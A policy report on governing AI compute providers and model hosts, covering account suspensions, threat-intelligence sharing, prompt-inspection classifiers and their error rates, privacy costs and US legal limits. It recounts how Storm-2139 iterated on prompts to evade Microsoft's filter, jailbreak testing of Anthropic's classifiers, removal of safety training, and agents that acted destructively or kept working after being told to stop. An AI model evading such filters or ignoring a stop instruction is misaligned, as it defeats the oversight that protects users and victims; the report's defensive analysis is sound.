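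Researchers have made more progress on proving which model produced an answer. A full cryptographic proof for a model with billions of parameters can take hundreds of seconds per request, far too slow for ordinary use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts this to milliseconds by checking samples of the calculation, but its proofs are somewhat larger and give statistical rather than complete assurance. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is designed to let anyone with an ordinary computer check that a host used the model it advertised, without learning the model's parameters or size.

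Such proofs need adversarial testing too. Kimpson and colleagues cite research showing that a "hollow" model can pass some cryptographic proofs of inference with little computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which sets out six layers of possible checks, acknowledges that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. For now, billing records and customer declarations are a more practical basis for regulation, with closer checks when the two don't match.

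### Misuse on a small scale

Neither usage records nor these proofs can show whether someone is using a model to cause harm. Suppose a hacker rents sixteen chips and runs gpt-oss-120b to find flaws in a hospital's software, and Brackwater does the same at the hospital's request. Their bills, power use and traffic could be almost identical, and both could prove that they ran an unmodified copy of the model.

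A small training job can also make a model more dangerous. Seferis and Fist note that people can cheaply remove the safety training from open-weight models, so a customer could do this without coming near a threshold meant for leading developers. A classifier might identify the job as training, but it couldn't distinguish it from one that adapts a model to a hospital's medical records.

Usage data are more useful for large-scale inference. The amount of computing indicates roughly how many copies of a model are running and how fast, so a provider could notice a customer that suddenly started running thousands of AI agents. It could also notice a small, steady account that began using fifty times its normal computing, perhaps because someone had stolen the password. In both cases the provider would have good reason to contact the customer, but it would need other evidence to know what the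 computing was being used for.

The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that the two will become harder to separate as models gain more of their ability from extra computing during use and from small adaptations after training. Regulators could still count a customer's operations, but the count would be a less reliable guide to what the customer's models can do.

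## Terms of service, suspensions and threat-intelligence sharing

Because providers can't tell Brackwater from a hacker from usage records alone, they mostly deal with misuse through their contracts. Customers agree to acceptable-use rules when they open an account. The provider decides whether a customer has broken them and can suspend the account, warn other companies or call the police.

### What customers agree to

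Microsoft described its rules when it sued a group that had misused its Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), new customers must give an accurate name, location and contact details. They also accept a general customer agreement and a code of conduct for generative AI. The rules forbid much that is legal, including all pornography.

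Customers may not rent out the service or use it to offer hosting without express permission. A customer that builds an application is responsible for how its users behave. It must check them for fraud at sign-up and afterwards, and strictly limit what the application accepts and produces. If Brackwater built its security tool on Azure, the contract would oblige it to police subscribers whom the 2024 US draft on identity checks would not have covered.

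Large cloud providers differ in how much warning they give before suspending a customer. In 2025, Google Cloud's standard terms generally gave customers 24 hours to correct a violation, except in emergencies. AWS's customer agreement let AWS suspend access as soon as it gave notice if the customer's use posed a security risk or breached the agreement. The difference could matter a great deal to a hospital that runs its appointment system in the cloud.

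A small AI cloud that only rents out chips may have similar clauses but fewer ways to discover a violation. If it can't see what its customers run, it has to rely mainly on outside complaints, failed payments and sudden changes in usage. With few staff to investigate, it may be tempted to ignore a complaint or close the account without asking questions.

### From an alert to a suspension

Suppose a hospital asks Brackwater to look for flaws in its software, and Brackwater uses the Azure service to do so. Microsoft's classifiers score each prompt and answer for possible harm. Other software examines the account over time, including how often its content is scored as harmful and how serious the harm is. If the system flags the account, an authorised employee may read the flagged text with a manager's approval and confirm or correct the finding. Microsoft stores prompts and outputs for up to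 30 days for this purpose.

When reviewers have confirmed enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. It typically lets the customer explain or fix the problem, except in severe or recurring cases. Brackwater could send its contract with the hospital, and the reviewer would have to judge whether the document was genuine. If the explanation fails, Microsoft may suspend or end access. The process the complaint describes includes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

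Microsoft lets approved customers avoid the review by turning off abuse monitoring if their data are confidential and misuse is unlikely, and it then stores none of their prompts. Brackwater's clients would like their source code to have this protection, but a company that searches for security flaws would have trouble showing that misuse is unlikely.

An alert can also come from outside, for example from a hacked company that finds a cloud provider's internet address in its logs. The provider should check its own records before acting, because the address may be out of date or the complaint may come from a competitor. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting companies, including cloud providers, to give customers reasons when they suspend an account for breaking their terms. It is less clear whether a company whose service only answers prompts counts as a hosting company.

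### Stolen access to Microsoft's models

In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images. An API key is a code that a customer's software sends with each request to show that it has permission. Microsoft investigated and learned that the keys were stolen. The content seems to have led Microsoft to detect the misuse, and account evidence then showed that the account holders were victims.

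Identity checks would not have stopped the group Microsoft calls Storm-2139, because it used keys stolen from genuine customers. Suspending the accounts would have punished those customers. A provider can usually do better by cancelling the stolen key and issuing a new one.

The group's software, de3u, let people with little technical skill request images through a simple screen. A relay server added a stolen key to each request and passed the request to Microsoft. The traffic went through a service run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and the relay saved the images at an AWS address. One defendant had also adapted the relay for Google's cloud, apparently using stolen Google keys. No single company could see the whole operation from its own records.

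The complaint also identifies three users who gained unlawful access but did not appear to create prohibited content. A system that scanned only for harmful images would have missed them, but checking for sign-ins from unusual places might have caught them.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* recounts that a court order let the company seize a website the group depended on. Members then blamed one another, and some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing referrals to police.

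The lawsuit achieved things a suspension could not, since Microsoft did not own the website or know who ran it. But Microsoft took about five months after the discovery to file the case. It considers the operation disrupted, although that doesn't show how many users found another seller of stolen access.

### Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their alleged aim was distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distil their own models, and Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic objects that the companies broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China and by Chinese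 companies' foreign subsidiaries.

The average account made only about 670 exchanges, which would be unremarkable for a business. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Some shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. Their prompts also included many variations on a request for the same narrow skill, so both account signals and content contributed to detection.

Anthropic then relied heavily on account signals, including IP addresses and request metadata, to work out who was responsible. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their services.

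The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI separately told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. The two accounts support each other, but both come from competitors of the accused companies, and outsiders can't check the underlying records.

The copiers bought access from proxy services, which resell it without permission. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of other customers. A new account replaced each one Anthropic banned, so individual bans did little until Anthropic could recognise the whole network.

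Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. This also makes access harder for honest customers like Brackwater. A small security company may now have to prove more about itself because others have posed as one.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user because of the content on their account, and the user later committed a mass shooting. O’Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

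On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI contacted investigators after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). After the police released the attacker's name, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting returning banned users had missed.

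People disagree about whether OpenAI should have called the police in 2025. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, from a law firm critical of the company, describes reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to alert the police. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports the province's allegation, which no court has tested, that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused.

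OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that it set a high threshold for referrals because frequent ones could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. If a service with 500 million users reported even one user in 100,000, the police would receive 5,000 reports, and very few of those people would ever have attacked anyone.

Even so, OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria. It may now refer a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a time, and mental health experts help to assess hard cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new rules. It is uncertain whether a call eight months earlier would have prevented the attack, since that would have depended on what the police found and could lawfully do.

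The public can't judge how well the reviewers applied the old threshold, because nobody has published the conversations. OpenAI refused to give them to the provincial government. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents about its practices and the attacker's use of its products, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court, as The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Privacy is a good reason not to publish users' conversations, but a weaker reason to withhold them from an independent official who could read them in confidence.

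Canada may replace some of these private rules with public ones. The government's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for cases involving violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires more of hosting companies. They must promptly inform the authorities if they learn of information suggesting a likely crime that threatens someone's life or safety, even if the danger isn't imminent.

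### What companies tell one another

A company that bans an account can warn other companies about it. The table lists the main kinds of information that could help them and how each could lead to a mistake.

| Information | How another company can use it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses | Look for sign-ins from the same address | Many people may share an address, or it may pass to someone else |
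| Payment details | Find other accounts that use the same card | The card may be stolen |
| Account patterns | Look for groups of accounts that act in step | An honest business may automate many accounts |
| Methods of attack | Test its own models and block the method | Honest security testers may use the same method |

Methods of attack are the least intrusive information to share, because another company can defend itself without learning who used them. Payment details identify people much more directly. Companies could limit the intrusion by exchanging coded versions of these details that reveal only matches, as Egan and Heim suggest for finding customers who split their orders.

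Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. The main industry body for such exchanges is the Frontier Model Forum. Its director told Congress in June that the forum has six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and has set up a system for sharing information (Meserole, 2026). The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes sharing between the companies as voluntary.

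The members signed the agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that it covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. Weaknesses include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. For threats, members may share information about possible attackers, their methods and technical signs of an attack, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The update reports that members have shared all three kinds of information covered by the agreement.

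These categories fit stolen API keys well but the Tumbler Ridge case poorly, because the user in that case was apparently a danger to other people rather than to the model. The membership is also small, so a customer whom OpenAI bans could go to a smaller host that receives none of the Forum's warnings.

### Legal protection for sharing

A company that shares information about a customer risks a lawsuit from the customer or an antitrust complaint about cooperating with competitors. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. The Act lets companies voluntarily share threat information with the government and each other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). According to Mondaq, the Act's main protections cover liability and antitrust claims and limit how the government can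 disclose the information or use it to regulate the company.

The Act has been in doubt for more than a year. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it 43 days later, on 12 November. It lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). Congress then renewed it until the end of September. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

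Business groups want Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the Act in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). If the Act lapses, some sharing remains legal, but a company's lawyers have to reconsider each exchange without the Act's protections, which may delay a warning that is useful for only a few hours.

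Even while it is in force, the Act covers only part of what AI companies might want to share. It protects sharing information about cybersecurity threats, which clearly includes stolen API keys. Companies must first remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. The copying of Claude is a harder case because the Act excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. Anthropic could argue that 24,000 fraudulent accounts involve much more than a breach of terms, and that they were not ordinary consumer accounts. The Act does not cover information about a user who describes a plan to shoot people, because that is not a cybersecurity threat.

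The Act also doesn't permit competitors to exchange customer lists or organise a boycott. A host can safely warn others about an address that is sending stolen keys. The large hosts would take a much greater risk if they agreed to refuse any customer that one of them had banned. Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer legal protection for sharing information about AI risks. Congress could provide it by listing the kinds of AI misuse that companies may report to each other, which would also let customers know what to expect.

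### Speed, mistakes and moving elsewhere

A fast suspension limits the harm an attacker can do, but it can also stop an honest business from working. Hearing from every customer before suspending them would often be impractical. At twenty minutes each, reviewing the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's case would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work. But most fraudsters probably wouldn't appeal, so a host could freeze suspicious new accounts at once and review those whose owners object. It could warn established customers first, unless the danger is urgent.

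Detailed reasons for a suspension can help attackers, just as a bank's reasons for refusing a customer can tip off a criminal. Storm-2139's software showed its users when Microsoft's filter had rejected a prompt, which helped them find wording that worked. A reasonable compromise would be to tell the customer which rule it allegedly broke and when, without revealing how the detection system works. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear any appeal.

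Sharing threat intelligence can make it much harder for a wrongly banned customer to find another host. Suppose each of five hosts wrongly bans 1 percent of honest security companies. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that all five would ban an honest company like Brackwater would be one in ten billion. If the other four copied the first host's decision, the chance would be 1 in 100. Real mistakes aren't independent, because security testing looks suspicious to every host, but copying decisions removes whatever protection a second review provides.

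Hosts can avoid much of this by sharing the evidence and each making their own decision. Warnings could expire, and a host that reverses a ban could be required to tell everyone who received the warning. Regulators could also require hosts to publish how many accounts they suspend, how many customers appeal and how many win. A high rate of successful appeals would suggest a host suspends too readily, though a low rate might only mean customers have given up appealing.

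Account bans work best against users who need a particular service. The companies that allegedly copied Claude wanted Claude's answers, so losing access would have set them back. Bans do much less against a hacker who can manage with an open-weight model on rented chips. When a user seems likely to hurt someone, closing the account does little to remove the danger, and a report to the police may be the only step that helps.

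## Inspecting prompts and outputs

OpenAI could flag the Tumbler Ridge account because its software scanned what the user typed. Most large model hosts check prompts and outputs this way, mainly under their own policies. If lawmakers made the practice compulsory, it would become a content-level obligation.

### How a host checks content

Classifiers that score prompts and answers for harm need a threshold for what counts as a violation. AWS sells such a classifier to companies that build applications. According to AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*, it gives each category of harm a score between 0 and 1, and the customer sets the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

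A host can use such scores to block a request or an answer immediately. It can also pass them to an abuse-monitoring system that looks for patterns over time. Microsoft runs both a real-time filter and abuse monitoring. Its customers can adjust the filter's thresholds, but Microsoft has to approve any request to turn off the filter or change the monitoring.

Known images of child sexual abuse need a different method. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each image and compares it with the codes of images that investigators have already identified. Amazon checks uploads to its photo storage service this way and has people verify the matches. Matching makes few mistakes, but it can't recognise a new image. OpenAI (2025) therefore uses a classifier as well as blocklists from organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. No comparable list exists for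 text, because people rarely phrase a request the same way twice.

When Microsoft's monitoring finds signs of abuse, the company may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. Microsoft says that another AI model normally reviews the sample first, and that the company does not store the text for that step. An employee may then examine difficult cases on a secured computer, looking up individual requests by number.

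### What three hosts store

The table compares the monitoring of Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The Google entries come from Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

| Host | What it stores for monitoring | Who may read it | Who can opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry, for models that Microsoft runs | Flagged prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | Authorised Microsoft employees | Customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme, if approved |
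| Amazon Bedrock | All traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and flagged traffic to most OpenAI models, for up to 30 days | AWS reviewers, for flagged Claude Fable traffic | Customers approved for a particular model |
| Google, for most of its own models | Suspicious prompts, for up to 90 days | Authorised Google employees | Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default |
| Google, for Claude Fable and recent GPT models | All prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | Authorised Google employees, for flagged prompts | Projects that the model's developer approves |

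These policies changed quickly in 2026. Bedrock documentation archived in April described AWS's abuse detection as fully automated, with no human access to prompts or outputs. In June, AWS required customers of Claude Fable 5 to let it share their text with Anthropic. By November, AWS had replaced that condition with review by its own staff. Customers who ask Bedrock to keep nothing can't use the model without special approval.

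Clouds can handle prompts and outputs differently even when they offer the same Claude model. On Bedrock, the text stays with AWS. Google's platform requires customers to let Google share the text with Anthropic. In Foundry, Anthropic runs the model itself and is the data processor, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. A customer who chose Foundry for Microsoft's privacy terms would therefore need to read Anthropic's terms as well.

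Large customers can avoid prompt logging more easily. A bank with a Google master agreement is exempt for most Google models, while Brackwater would probably sign up under the standard online terms and have no exemption. Encryption keys held by the customer don't protect these logs. In August, Google Cloud still offered a form for requesting an exception, but its November page on abuse monitoring doesn't mention one.

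After a customer opts out, Microsoft may still use software to review prompts as they arrive, and may limit the customer's account if the software finds severe or recurring abuse. Microsoft warns that its detection may be less accurate without human review.

Providers keep some copies of customer data for reasons unrelated to abuse monitoring. Google's platform caches customer data for up to 24 hours by default to answer requests faster. If a customer connects a model to Google Maps, Google stores the prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the customer can't turn this off, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. A law limiting retention would have to specify whether it covers these copies.

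### Models that customers run themselves

A company that only rents out chips normally has no comparable point at which to inspect content. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* distinguishes models that Microsoft hosts from models that customers deploy on dedicated virtual machines. Microsoft can screen prompts to a model it hosts as they pass through its service, but the customer manages the infrastructure on dedicated machines. If Brackwater downloads a model and runs it elsewhere, Brackwater alone is responsible for the data.

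To inspect those prompts, the compute provider would have to get inside the customer's machine.

The boundary between providing computing and providing a model isn't always clear. Amazon's Nova Forge lets customers build their own versions of Amazon's models and run them on SageMaker Inference, a managed service. According to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, AWS may run classifiers on the inputs and outputs but doesn't store them. An inspection duty would therefore work better if it depended on who operates the software that receives the prompts, rather than on whether the provider calls its product computing or a model.

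### What content shows that accounts do not

A verified, paying customer can still ask for help causing harm, and neither identity checks nor usage records show whether the code Brackwater is examining belongs to a client or a victim. The prompts may name the target and describe how the user plans to use the result.

Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude helped choose which files to take, analysed victims' finances to set the ransom and wrote the demands.

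This customer might have looked like a busy programmer from the account data alone. The prompts and outputs identified the victims and showed that the user was extorting them. Anthropic then built a new classifier for this kind of activity. But the victims had already lost their data, so inspection did more to stop further attacks than to prevent the first ones.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six important points in each attack. Usage data would also have shown that the requests came far faster than a person could type, but honest customers run fast automated agents too. The prompts and outputs showed what the agents were doing and to whom, so Anthropic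 could warn the organisations affected.

Some users need very little computing. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report described accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users asked ChatGPT to help write proposals for large-scale monitoring of social media. Drafting such a proposal takes about as much computing as drafting a marketing plan.

These reports are the best public evidence for inspection, but the companies selected the cases and hold the records. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's espionage report contained no technical indicators they could check. The reports also describe successes, so they can't show how many similar campaigns the classifiers missed.

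Content can also reveal harm that the customer doesn't intend. Anthropic reported in 2026 that some attempted misuse involved stolen business credentials, and that AI agents had sometimes behaved destructively on their own. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps working after its user tells it to stop. Checking an honest customer's identity doesn't help in these cases, but a record of the agent's instructions and actions could show what went wrong.

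### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a host receives 100 million requests a day and one in a million is harmful. The classifier detects 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. The share of alerts that are true is:

True share = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of requests that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Of the 100 harmful requests, the classifier catches 95. It also flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so about one alert in 1,050 is for a harmful request. If a person spent two minutes on each alert, the host would need more than 400 full-time reviewers.

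Raising the detection rate would hardly help, since even a perfect rate would add only five true alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001 percent would reduce false alerts to 1,000.

A second stage can have the same effect. Suppose a slower, more careful AI model reviews every alert, keeps 90 percent of the true ones and dismisses 99 percent of the false ones. Human reviewers would then see about 86 true alerts and 1,000 false ones. One in 13 would be true, and five reviewers could handle them all. But the host would miss 14 harmful requests a day instead of five.

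This works only if the second model doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Brackwater's requests may look to both models like preparation for an attack. If the second model dismissed only 80 percent of the false alerts, 20,000 would remain.

Pooling alerts by account helps when harmful requests come in clusters. Suppose a million accounts each send 100 requests a day, five of them each send 20 harmful requests a day, and the host investigates any account with at least five alerts in a day. If false alarms occurred at random, the host would investigate about one honest account every two weeks and would almost certainly catch all five harmful accounts.

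In practice, false alarms would be concentrated among customers with unusual work. If 100 of the accounts belonged to security companies and the classifier wrongly flagged 10 percent of their requests, about 98 of those companies would reach five alerts on a typical day. The host would still have only about 100 accounts to investigate, which is manageable. It could also use the identity checks described earlier to record that Brackwater is a genuine security company, so that reviewers don't have to start over each day. It would still need to watch for a stolen key, because a thief would benefit from Brackwater's good record.

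Pooling alerts does little to catch a person who makes a single harmful request. If 100 people each made one such request, almost none of their accounts would reach five alerts. For subjects such as biological weapons, where one answer could do great harm, the host has to act on individual requests and accept more false alarms.

Pooling doesn't always require stored prompts. Under its April policy, AWS looked for recurring abuse in classifier results and kept none of the text on Bedrock. Under a policy like that, Brackwater's record might contain only dates, categories and scores. Anthropic argues that such records aren't enough for its strongest models, because espionage and extortion may become visible only when software analyses many requests together. If every step looks harmless and receives a low score, adding up the scores won't reveal the campaign. The case for keeping text therefore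 depends on how much serious misuse is made up of steps that look harmless individually, and the companies have published little evidence on this.

### Published error rates

The monitoring pages of Microsoft, AWS and Google give no error rates for their systems. Developers have published some figures for particular classifiers, mostly from their own tests.

Llama Guard 3, an open-weight classifier that Meta released in 2024 to detect many kinds of harm, had a false-alarm rate of 4 percent on Meta's English test, according to its model card. Test prompts are usually harder to classify than ordinary traffic, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower.

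Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested classifiers that Anthropic built mainly to block help with dangerous weapons. In a test with 10,000 synthetic prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards, 4.4 percent succeeded, compared with 86 percent without the classifiers. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A check that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. The system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic.

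| Classifier | Reported rate | Equivalent in 100 million harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% false alarms on test prompts | 4 million |
| Constitutional Classifiers | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | 380,000 |
| The example above | 0.1% false alarms | 100,000 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.05% refusals | 50,000 |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the classifiers cover different subjects and the researchers tested them on different text. A refusal also intrudes less on the user's privacy than an alert that sends the conversation to a human reviewer.

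Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration reported in 2025 that a classifier for nuclear weapons had caught 94.8 percent of harmful prompts and raised no false alarms in a test of only a few hundred synthetic prompts. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1 percent, which would produce a million false alerts a day in the example. Once deployed, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarised flagged conversations as a group, identified them as harmless.

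A law that requires providers to inspect content should also require them to publish error rates measured on real traffic. Independent auditors could check a random sample of alerts to estimate how many were false. Finding harmful requests that the classifier missed is harder. If one request in a million is harmful, an auditor who read 10,000 unflagged requests would probably find none.

### What inspection costs in privacy

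With the two-stage system in the example, employees would still read about 365,000 harmless requests a year. Some would contain trade secrets, such as the source code of Brackwater's clients. Others might contain a patient's symptoms or a lawyer's notes on a case. Many of Anthropic's business customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports, and they wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own employees.

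A host stores far less text if it keeps only what the classifier flags. At 100 million requests a day, a host that kept all traffic for 30 days would hold three billion requests at a time, compared with about three million if it kept only flagged requests. Anthropic, however, may keep prompts and outputs for up to two years if its classifiers flag them as violations, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

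Stored conversations can leak. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories. A leak from an archive kept specifically for abuse monitoring could be worse, because the archive may collect the most sensitive requests in one place. An attacker who obtained Brackwater's logs could learn about flaws that its clients hadn't yet repaired. Courts can also demand the logs. In 2025, a US court required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case.

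People may also avoid asking legitimate questions if they think someone might read them. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. AI users might react less strongly to automated checks by a company, but a prompt often reveals much more about a person than the title of an article they read. A patient who leaves out an embarrassing symptom may get worse advice, and the host would have no record of the harm.

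Businesses have objected more openly. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) reports that customers complained that compulsory retention made it hard to use Anthropic's best models with sensitive information. Anthropic then offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention. Large companies could negotiate because Anthropic wanted their business, an advantage a patient using a free chatbot doesn't have.

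### Inspection with less exposure

The schemes that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 both limit what the host's employees can read, but they differ in who receives the warnings.

Anthropic's flags go to the customer's own security team. This works for a bank whose employee has lost a password, but it would help little if Brackwater's founder were the attacker, because the founder's own company would receive the warning. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems would still apply. The temporary zero-retention option covers only customers' internal applications unless Anthropic agrees otherwise, so it might not cover the security tool that Brackwater sells to subscribers.

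OpenAI receives the type and severity of each risk, so it can act against a dishonest customer without reading the text. But if the signal is wrong, Brackwater may have to show OpenAI its clients' code to prove its innocence. When OpenAI previewed the system, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the company hadn't published the technical details, so outsiders couldn't check its claims. Zero data retention has never applied to OpenAI's consumer plans.

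Aggregated analysis can find patterns across many users without showing anyone a particular conversation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain, Handa et al., 2024) describes a system in which Claude summarises conversations and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few users, and shows analysts a description of each remaining group. Anthropic used the system to find a network of automated accounts producing spam, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules.

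The minimum group size protects people with unusual problems, but it also hides a lone attacker. Clio is therefore better suited to discovering new kinds of misuse, or checking where classifiers make mistakes, than to catching the extortionist in Anthropic's report. A summary may still contain a private detail that the model failed to remove. To act against an account, the host also has to link the pattern back to individual users, who then lose much of the protection.

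Google uses another method for a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser restrictions on cybersecurity work. It stores the logs in the customer's environment and creates "anonymized shingles". In text analysis, shingles are short overlapping fragments used to find similar passages. They reveal less than a full prompt, but one containing a distinctive line of source code could still identify a project.

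A host could also run its classifiers in protected hardware. The customer's software would check the hardware's attestation before sending a prompt, and the classifier would release only an alert. Tetali of OpenAI argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing, encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards while giving customers firm guarantees about how a provider uses their data.

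The guarantee depends on the security of the hardware. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, extracted secret keys from the protected modes of Intel and AMD processors using inexpensive equipment and physical access to the machine. It could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. Cloud operators have physical access to their own machines, so customers would still have to trust the operators or rely on outside inspections.

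Attestation also doesn't show that the program's rules are reasonable. A host could change a biological weapons classifier to detect political speech, and the hardware would attest to the new version too. Customers would need an auditor to examine each update and publish what the classifier detects. The classifier would still make mistakes about companies like Brackwater, and someone would often have to read the prompts to correct them.

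## Legal limits on compelled inspection in the United States and Europe

Model hosts that scan prompts today mostly do so by choice. In the United States, a law ordering them to scan would face constitutional objections that don't apply to a company's own policy. The EU has banned some such orders, though it is unclear whether the ban protects AI companies.

### When a provider acts for the government

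The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a judge's warrant to search for evidence of a crime. The amendment restricts only the government, so if Microsoft reads Brackwater's prompts to enforce its own terms, Brackwater may have a complaint under its contract but not under the Constitution. If the government makes Microsoft read the prompts, Microsoft may count as a government agent, in which case its search has to meet the same standard as a police search.

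The Supreme Court has not given a clear test for when a private company becomes a government agent. Lu describes three approaches that federal appeals courts have developed.

| Appeals courts | What they ask |
|---|---|
| Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits | Did the government know about the search and accept it? Did the company intend to help the government or to serve its own ends? |
| First Circuit | How far did the government instigate, join or control the search? Whom did the company mainly aim to help? |
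| Sixth and Eighth Circuits | Did the company perform a public function, did the government compel the search, or did the two cooperate? One "yes" is enough. |

A law ordering hosts to scan prompts would clearly count as compulsion in the Sixth and Eighth Circuits. Elsewhere, a host could argue that it would have scanned anyway. Courts have accepted thin evidence of a private motive. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), Facebook's bare statement that it had "an independent business purpose" for looking for child-abuse images was enough.

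This argument would work better for a model host than for a compute provider. Large hosts have scanned prompts for years, but there is no public sign that the main compute providers examine the models their customers train. Lu notes that a compute provider could point to its acceptable-use policy, which bans illegal activity. But if the provider began inspecting customers' data only when a statute required it, a court would have good reason to doubt that its motive was private.

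The Supreme Court has also treated some searches by private companies as government searches because regulations called for them. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test workers for drugs after serious accidents and encouraged other tests. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to both, but it allowed the tests without warrants because they were meant to prevent accidents.

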